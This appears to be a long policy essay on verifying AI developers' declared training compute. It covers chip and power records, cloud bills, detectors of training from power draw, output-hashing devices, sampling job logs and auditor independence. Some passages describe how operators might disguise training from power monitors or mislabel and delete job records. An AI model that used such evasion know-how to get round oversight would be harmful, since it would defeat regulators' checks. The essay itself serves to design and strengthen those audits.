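| Chip purchases | How many accelerators a developer bought | Nearly exact for deliveries, poor for location and use | Low |
| Electricity | Whether chips were idle or busy, and sometimes what kind of work they did | Too coarse to find a missing 1% | Low for utility bills, moderate for meters on site |
| Cloud provider's records | What hardware a customer rented, and for how long | Nearly exact for hours, an upper limit for operations | Low for bills, moderate for telemetry |
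| Network traffic | Which chips worked together, and what entered or left | Potentially high, but largely untested | High |
| Re-running sampled work | Whether a declared job did what the developer claims | High for the sampled work | Very high |

Purchase records can be used to check the number of chips at the start of the balance. An inventory that left out 800 of the 100,000 chips would miss about 7 million accelerator-hours in a year. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip vendors to disclose large sales, which a regulator could compare with each developer's inventory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that public information is enough to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But a sale doesn't show where a chip is or whether anyone has plugged it in, so someone still has to count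 the chips on site.

### Electricity

Every operation uses energy, so a meter outside the developer's control can provide some independent evidence of how much computing was done. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating hours of use from the energy consumed during training, which the EU already asks developers to document. Energy data work much less well for counting operations.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate how much undeclared work a trusted electricity meter could miss. In their tests, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and nearly twofold with the data, so the same electricity reading could reflect very different amounts of computation.

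The undeclared work that an auditor can't rule out is expressed as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. If the auditor knows that format and has a perfect meter, the worst-case share is between 0.41 and 1.16. (It can exceed 1 because chips work faster in less precise formats.) Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use lowers the upper figure to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knows the chips' clock speed, which nobody can yet verify from outside. With further assumptions about the undeclared work and the chips' idle power, it falls to 0.059.

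For the fleet of 100,000 chips, even 0.059 would leave room for about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year, almost 19 times the EU threshold. This extrapolation is crude, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and regard a bound for a whole facility as an open problem. Still, the gap is so large that electricity measurements are unlikely to reveal a missing 1% soon. They are better suited to checking idle time. The A100 drew only 63 to 96 watts with no work running, so a building full of supposedly idle chips should use little electricity.

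A power meter can also help identify the type of work a site is doing. During large training runs, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings of a site that was mainly serving a model. It needed only two readings a second.

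They also tested eight strategies an operator might use to avoid detection. Over a day of monitoring, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective strategy, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training tests, that strategy required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

These results are promising for cases like the earlier 80/20 example, where a developer describes a site as mostly inference when all of it is training. They are little evidence that the detector could find the missing 1%, because the main training run in the simulations accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. The detector would also respond to other work with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tried it on measurements from a real data centre.

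### Checking declared work from a chip's supply current

Measurements at the chip are much more informative. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, non-AI work and three declared activities: generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

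Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of the declared activities alone, and the model flagged any five-second stretch that looked unlike them, so an auditor doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise training. Two earlier detectors that learned from labelled examples of training reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but they did much worse on some disguises they had not seen.

The new monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained disguised training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared activity.

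With a probe on each of 100,000 chips, that false-alarm rate would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The estimate of the rate is also uncertain, because the chip was in use for only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The experiment used a model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it.

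The weakest point is the reference, which consists of recordings of permitted work. If a declared activity is missing from it, the monitor usually sounds an alarm almost continuously whenever that activity runs, so the mistake is obvious. But if the reference contains training, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that auditors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with work they know to be training. The recordings should also span several days, because monitors using references from a single session flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

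An alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. The monitor sounded the alarm almost all the time during undeclared non-AI work. It would probably suit a site that serves a few models much better than a research cluster, where jobs change every week and each new kind of job would need its own recording.

### Cloud providers' records

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what cloud companies could confirm for a regulator, based partly on interviews with six of them. The companies already collect billing data, which customers would find very difficult or impossible to alter. Many also measure power, network use and chip activity to keep their clusters running well.

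The bill gives an upper limit on the compute used in any one training run, because a job can't use more than the customer rented. For example, a developer that rented fewer than 28 million H100-hours in total could not have performed 10²⁶ operations in BF16, even at full speed. If all the Claude models were trained on rented chips, bills like this could support some of Sam McCandlish's claims about their compute without revealing anything about the models themselves.

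A regulator that used hardware rentals to decide which customers to examine would need to set the threshold carefully. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the same duration and utilisation, a calculation from the chip's peak BF16 throughput gives about 38,000, so a threshold of 60,000 would miss some customers capable of such a run.

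Telemetry can narrow the estimate and suggest what kind of work a customer was doing, without the provider reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that identified AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They caution that researchers generated most of the data for such studies themselves, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

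The records are also scattered. A developer may rent from several providers, so a regulator would have to add up the hours from all of them. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report the speed of the hardware each customer uses as well as the total, since each provider might see only part of a run. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it hard for the EU to demand the records. They suggest developers could voluntarily ask their providers to release the records, which seems a sensible start.

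### When the developer owns the data centre

The cloud bill loses most of its value as independent evidence when the developer and the provider are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so a statement from its cloud business would be another internal record. The problem is less severe when the provider is a close partner. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it, so they have some interest in its regulatory position, though false invoices would also put the accuracy of their own accounts at risk.

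Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply computing power to themselves, so a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal. The resulting records would still not be independent. At a site the developer owns, an auditor has to rely more on the chip maker's sales records, the electricity company's meter and a physical count of the machines. Instruments inside the building would also help if the auditor controls them.

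An owned site is easier to audit in one respect, because all its chips belong to one company. The balance can cover the whole building, and every chip-hour should appear in one set of accounts. On a shared cloud, by contrast, a developer's idle machines may go to another customer within minutes.

### Network traffic

Traffic inside a cluster shows which chips are working together. In the 80/20 example, the chips the developer declared as separate inference servers would be exchanging data as parts of one training run. Heim and colleagues list this traffic among the measurements cloud providers could use to identify a workload.

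A different check could use the traffic that crosses the cluster's boundary. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would hash all data passing between a cluster and the outside world. The developer would store the data, and the auditor would receive only the hashes. The auditor would later pick some hashes at random, and the developer would have to produce the matching data and repeat the work behind it in a secure facility. There, the auditor could learn whether the results matched without reading them.

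Each side has reason to distrust the other's equipment, so the design uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre. Both sides can then check what the device sends without being able to interfere with it.

An auditor needs more random checks to detect a smaller share of false records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would give the auditor a 96% chance of finding at least one.

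The storage is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips serving a model would send out at most about 1,260 petabytes of data a year. Disks to hold that much would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost, and they expect more efficient storage to reduce the expense greatly.

The study has no detection results because nobody has built the device. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while the example cluster would send about 8,000 times as much. Commercial network equipment already works at the necessary speeds, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

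A harder problem is that repeated work doesn't always give the same output, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, this tolerance could let about 40 megabits of unverified data leave a 200,000-chip cluster each second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect more reproducible software to close much of this gap.

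The design also assumes that the cluster has no other connection to the outside. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster, but the chips could still do that work. The design is useful to overseers interested in internal deployment because the company's other sites count as outside, so requests from staff there to an unreleased model would also leave hashes.

### Re-running sampled work

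An auditor can test a declared training job by repeating part of it. The auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, reruns a stretch of training with the same data and code, and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Unlike a power reading or a bill, this tests what the job computed.

The auditor should sample stretches by accelerator-hour rather than by job. Suppose a year's history lists 10,000 jobs, and one false entry accounts for 1% of the accelerator-hours. A random sample of 300 jobs would have about a 3% chance of including that entry. Picking 300 accelerator-hours at random and checking the job that used each one would raise the chance to 95%.

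Repeating even a small sample takes a lot of hardware. Re-running 300 stretches that each used 4,096 chips for an hour would take about 1.2 million accelerator-hours, or 0.14% of the example fleet's total for the year. The auditor would need 4,096 chips for twelve and a half days. It would make sense to follow the nuclear inspectors' approach by checking every job roughly through its hours and power use, and re-running only a few.

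Repeating a run exactly also requires records the scheduler doesn't keep, such as software versions and how the program grouped its data. Cankaya and colleagues report that running a model on the same hardware with the same software and grouping can already give identical results. They add that in April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that produces identical results for a large model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

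Re-running is the most intrusive check, because someone has to handle the model's weights, training data and code. A secure facility that reports only whether the results match would reduce the risk of a leak, but developers would still have to trust it with their most valuable secrets.

It is also limited to declared work, so it is much more useful alongside the balance of hours. If verified work fills nearly all of a cluster's capacity, little is left for anything else.

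### Clusters that nobody declared

All these checks except purchase records start from a known cluster. If a cluster is missing from the developer's list, its chips, jobs and idle hours are also missing from the balance, so the remaining accounts can still agree.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on monitoring known facilities. They think that as the amount of compute that matters falls, finding hidden facilities is likely to become impractical first. The table summarises their account of what satellite images can reveal and shows how long each cluster would take to perform 10²⁵ operations, assuming 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

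| H100s | Approximate power | What satellite images can show | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large, distinctive site | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for the building's size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

A cluster near the limit of reliable detection could therefore cross the EU threshold in a month. That limit is uncertain because it comes largely from one analysis, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten say that intelligence agencies may do better, but also that they can't rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner is hiding them.

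Nuclear inspectors face the same problem and don't rely on accounts alone. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the IAEA also uses satellite images and takes environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear activity. Its monitoring uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s. Computation leaves no such traces, so inspectors can't use environmental samples to check compute records.

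A finished model's test results give some evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating that compute with scaling laws, which relate training compute to performance. A regulator could then question a developer whose declared clusters seem too small for the model it has released. The estimate would be rough, because better algorithms also improve performance, and the method wouldn't help with a model that the developer keeps in-house.

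A company is probably more likely to give a regulator an incomplete list of its computing resources than to hide an entire building. It might leave out chips rented by a subsidiary, a cluster abroad or capacity borrowed from a partner, possibly by mistake. Other companies' records are then the best place to look for omissions. Erben and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers to identify their large customers, as banks do, and using chip sales and public information to map large clusters and their owners. A regulator could compare each developer's list with that map before reading any job logs.

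## Carrying out an audit

Nobody appears to have published an audit of a frontier developer's training compute. The closest equivalent is a financial audit, in which an outsider tests a company's own books, and most of the same steps apply. Suppose the developer of Atlas 2 tells the European Commission that the model's cumulative training compute was 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The figure leaves out a further 2 × 10²⁴ operations that another team used in January to generate private synthetic data.

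### Fixing the claim and preserving the records

The auditor should first get the developer to state its claim in a form that evidence could disprove. The developer must specify the model version, the counting rule and the date on which the count stops. "8.5 × 10²⁴ operations" alone is not specific enough, because that total is correct under Erben and colleagues' counting rule but wrong under the Commission's.

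Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits of AI companies before the companies make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify. Compute is easier to audit than risk because it has a unit and, in the EU, a written counting rule. Claims about internal use can also be precise. OpenAI reported that all workloads using its research model's family had stopped by 23 July. That claim specified a set of checkpoints and a date, so a list of running jobs could have disproved it.

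On the same day, the auditor should tell the developer in writing to stop deleting records. Administrators would have to lift Slurm's age limits on records, switch off the timers that delete finished Kubernetes Jobs, and save detailed telemetry before the monitoring software reduces it to summaries. They should also give the auditor a hash of the job database so that later changes can be detected. The instruction should go directly to the people who run these systems, because a manager might take a week to pass it on and Kubernetes discards events after an hour by default. A private auditor can give this instruction only if its contract allows it.

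### Listing the clusters and extracting the logs

The auditor then needs a list of every cluster, cloud account and scheduler database the developer uses. The infrastructure team can supply one list, but the finance department should supply another from its payments to cloud providers and its register of chips. Any cluster that appears on only one list needs an explanation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* treats companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that they can't divide one model's development between them. The auditor should likewise include the partners' compute. The next step is to compare recorded hours with the fleet's capacity.

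The auditor should watch an administrator run the query that extracts the job history, or personally run it from a read-only account. In Slurm, the query has to override the defaults, which would leave out most of the history. The auditor should keep the query text, the row count and a hash of the output file. A copy of Slurm's settings, with their change history, would show whether anyone had turned off job records or shortened the retention period.

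One simple test is to submit a few small jobs of known length before the extraction, cancelling one and requeuing another. All of them should appear in the export with the right hours. This tests whether the system records jobs properly today, but it may have been set up differently last year.

### Tracing in both directions

The auditor starts from the reported figure of 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations and asks for the calculation behind it. The total is made up of 6 × 10²⁴ for pretraining, 1 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning updates and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for the samples. Each part should be traceable to a list of jobs. The auditor recalculates the jobs' accelerator-hours, checks the chips' speed and utilisation, and confirms from the batch scripts that the jobs worked on Atlas 2's checkpoints. This can catch arithmetic mistakes and jobs counted twice. It would find no error in Atlas 2's figure, because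 everything included in the figure belongs there.

To find the omission, the auditor has to start from the job history and work forward. It picks an inference job from January, among others, and uses the record of the job's output to trace it to the dataset that Atlas 2 trained on. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total rises to at least 10.5 × 10²⁴, so the developer should have notified the Commission.

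Financial auditors also work in both directions. They trace from the accounts to the underlying documents to find entries that don't belong, and from the documents to the accounts to find entries that are missing. A developer near a compute threshold gains by leaving work out, so an auditor should spend most of its time tracing from the documents to the accounts. It should do the opposite if the developer is reporting how much compute it devotes to safety research, because the developer would then gain by including work that doesn't belong.

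Auditors can also start from invoices. A developer that bought synthetic data from a supplier will have a bill for it, even though its own scheduler has no entry for the work. In a related argument, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* supports separate cost and compute thresholds because each can expose errors or fraud in the other.

### How many jobs to check

Tracing one job forward takes time, so the auditor has to work from a sample. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips in the previous section recorded 762.1 million accelerator-hours of jobs in a year. If 1% of those hours, about 7.6 million, had false labels, they would account for 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation, just enough to take a model over the EU threshold.

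To draw the sample, the auditor lists the jobs in order with a running total of their hours, picks a random number between 1 and 762.1 million, and takes the job whose range contains that number. A job twice as long is then twice as likely to come up. Each draw has a 99% chance of missing the mislabelled hours, so the chance that 299 independent draws all miss them is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

and the chance of hitting them at least once is just over 95%. With 298 draws it is just under.

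This assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the auditor recognises a false label on seeing one. A job labelled "evaluation" whose transcripts were later used as training data looks genuine unless someone recorded where the transcripts went. The table shows what happens when the auditor misses some false labels, or when there are fewer to find.

| Share of hours mislabelled | False labels the auditor recognises | Chance that 299 draws expose one | Draws needed for 95% |
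|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | One in five | 45% | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | All | 26% | 2,995 |

An auditor who recognises only one in five false labels needs a sample five times as large as one who recognises them all. Better records make false labels easier to recognise, so they can save more work than a better sampling method.

The auditor can also reduce the work by looking where false labels would help the developer. Suppose jobs with labels that the counting rule excludes, such as evaluation and customer service, make up 40% of the recorded hours. If all the false labels are in this group, they account for 2.5% of it, and 119 draws are enough. The auditor should still make some draws from the rest, in case the assumption is wrong.

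The auditor should choose the random numbers only after taking a hash of the exported job history. If the developer learns the numbers before it hands over the history, it can prepare explanations for the few hundred jobs the auditor will sample and ignore the others.

If the auditor finds no false labels in 299 draws, and would have recognised any that were there, it can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the recorded hours are mislabelled. Finding one false label raises that limit to about 1.6% and gives the auditor a reason to examine every job from the same team or with the same label, which is probably more useful than the revised percentage.

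Sampling can't detect work that is absent from the records. If the developer deleted the records of the 7.6 million hours instead of mislabelling them, the remaining records would pass however many the auditor sampled. The auditor would then have to rely on comparing the recorded hours with the fleet's capacity and, beyond that, on testimony from people who remember the work.

### Interviews and the level of assurance

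Interviews are most useful after the tracing, when the auditor has particular jobs to ask about. Scheduler administrators know when recording failed and who asked for entries to change. Researchers know which branches they abandoned and where they found their data. The auditor should interview them separately, without their managers, and ask some of them the same questions. One good question is "Which clusters did you use this year?", because the auditor can compare the answers with the list. The auditor should also tell interviewees that, as Erben and colleagues note, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

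The auditors end by stating how much confidence the evidence supports. Financial auditors distinguish reasonable assurance, where they state that the figures are right in all important respects, from limited assurance, where they say only that they found no reason to think the figures are wrong. A compute audit could use the same two levels.

The closer a model's declared total is to the threshold, the smaller the error that matters. Atlas 2's declared total is 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations below the EU's threshold, and H100s at 40% utilisation could perform that many in about a million accelerator-hours. If the auditor can't account for a million accelerator-hours, it shouldn't give reasonable assurance that the model is below the threshold. For a model with a declared total of 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the unexplained hours would have to be more than five times as many to reach the threshold.

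The statement should include the counting rule, the clusters covered, the number of draws and any period without records. If the auditor did not search for undeclared clusters, the statement should include that too.

### The records a developer should keep

Erben and colleagues say developers should keep records for a regulator of the clusters allocated to each training phase, measured utilisation, the estimation method with its assumptions, the training time, and the model's architecture. A regulator could use these records to redo the calculation for work the developer had declared, but they would not help it find the January dataset.

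*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes an itemised report. For each activity, including data curation and testing, the developer would describe the purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. An auditor could then challenge a decision to leave something out. But the developer still writes the list of activities, so the auditor also needs the records to rebuild it.

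The minimum set below combines both lists and adds what an auditor would need to trace jobs forward.

| Record | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Dated inventory of chips, owned and rented, by cluster | Sets the total against which recorded hours have to balance, and identifies each chip's peak speed |
| Full job history, with restarts and batch scripts | Gives the accelerator-hours, and is the only list that includes work the developer chose not to count |
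| Measured speed and number format for each phase | Converts hours into operations |
| Architecture and token counts | Allow a second estimate that doesn't depend on the job history |
| Lineage of each checkpoint, with a fingerprint of its weights | Connects jobs to a model, and shows whether an abandoned branch really had no descendants |
| Origin of each synthetic dataset: generating model, jobs, and tokens produced and kept | Exposes inference that became training |
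| Serving records: checkpoint, tokens by purpose, credentials and destination of output | Show which unreleased models were running and for whom, and help to test "evaluation" labels |
| Itemised calculation, with reasons for each exclusion | Lets a regulator recalculate the total under a different rule |
| Dated approvals and reservations | Show when the developer knew that a model would cross a threshold |
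| Cloud invoices and electricity bills | Come from outside the company |
| Log of corrections, deletions and changes to settings | Separates a routine clean-up from a convenient one |

Job records are small enough that storage is a weak reason not to keep them. Even at 10 kilobytes per job, records of the four million jobs that Meta's engineers studied would take up 40 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's weights in a 16-bit format. Serving records take up much more space, so a developer could reasonably keep full records only for requests to unreleased models and daily totals for the rest.

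### Who could carry out the audit

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. But these powers concern the model. To get job records, the Commission would have to use its separate power to request information. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention entering a data centre or watching an administrator run a query.

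Evaluators working inside the companies have less authority but can see more. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish their findings without a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

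METR's study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic is the closest anyone has publicly come to a compute audit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for just over eleven weeks. METR used Anthropic's compute data to help explain why the company's models were improving, but the published account does not describe any attempt to check that data against job records.

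In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. All four specialise in how models behave or work internally, so compute accounting would be outside their usual work. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges there that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

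Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. Those standards would be a natural place to require developers to keep a job history for a set period, but it's unclear from the published commitments whether they will.

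State law is changing more slowly. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws signed in September. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone unregistered from carrying out covered audits after that. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That could include how a developer decides whether a model exceeds SB 53's compute threshold, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a compute total that an auditor could check. Illinois went further in July by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

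The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California laws because they would create separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing. This objection is weaker for compute accounting, which has no common standard for a state to disrupt.

| Arrangement | Access or power | Does it cover compute records? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Information requests, model evaluations, fines | Not by name, but an information request could include them |
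| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk teams | METR has reviewed compute data, but has not reported auditing a total |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Not among the announced tasks |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Set by each agreement | No announced compute audit |
| White House Accord auditors | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| California's registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Possibly, to check whether SB 53 applies |

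### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic will pay Accenture, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence that the source of funding matters.

Gujarat required factories with high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an alternative that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested with the state's regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years, while the others kept the old one. Under the new system, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and received a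 fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of their readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

The researchers then took their own pollution measurements at both groups of factories. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than who the auditor was.

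A compute threshold gives an auditor the same temptation to report a figure just below the line, so the basic lesson probably applies here too. The remedy is harder to copy. Random assignment works when there are hundreds of factories and a large pool of auditors, but only six companies agreed to the December deadline and few evaluators could do the work. Nobody can measure last year's accelerator-hours again, whereas the second team in Gujarat could take another reading at a chimney. Because the researchers changed several things at once, their results don't show how much central payment would achieve without the repeat readings.

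A second auditor could still repeat part of the first one's work from the preserved records. Suppose the first auditor makes 299 draws and passes three false labels. If the second rechecks 60 of those draws, chosen at random, it has about an even chance of picking at least one of the three. An auditor who expected such a recheck every year would run a serious risk of getting caught if it knowingly passed false labels.

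An auditor can also depend on a company in ways other than payment. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

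Gyges is right about authority, and a company could end a voluntary arrangement just when it became uncomfortable. But the published record is more encouraging. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left out the second finding. Compute audits also depend less on judgement than risk reviews do, so a second auditor could more easily expose a lenient one.

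Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. For compute audits, the state could collect a fee from every covered developer and choose the auditor itself. That would keep the most useful part of the Gujarat design even with a small pool.

### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors can take away. A full job history would show a competitor when the next model began training, how many chips it uses and how the company divides its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, it said the cuts were "aimed at removing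 confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Auditors are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. An auditor with the job histories of several developers would be a much more attractive target.

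On-site review removes much of this risk. The auditor reads the records on the developer's premises and takes away only its conclusions, the list of draws and the hashes. METR's staff already use Anthropic's equipment. But the developer controls the machine the auditor works on, so the auditor should run its own software to check the hashes and select the sample.

To balance the hours, the auditor needs the cluster, start time, end time and number of accelerators for every job. It needs the names, scripts and datasets only for the jobs it draws and those they lead to. With 299 draws from four million jobs, the developer would at first reveal the full entries for fewer than one in 13,000. The developer could use a tree of hashes to prove that those entries came unchanged from the complete log.

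The published result can be even less detailed. A regulator might receive the total to two significant figures while the public learns only whether the model is above the threshold. But the counting rule, the level of assurance and the gaps in the records should never be redacted, because without them a reader can't tell what the auditor checked. METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which seems the least an auditor should accept.

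Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. If each draw took three hours to trace, 299 draws would take one person about 900 hours, or 22 working weeks, compared with roughly 28 for METR's study. Reconciliation and interviews might double the work, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. The same audit could be a burden for a small company with one model near the EU threshold. However, the company would have a much shorter job history, so an auditor might be able to check every large job and sample only the rest.
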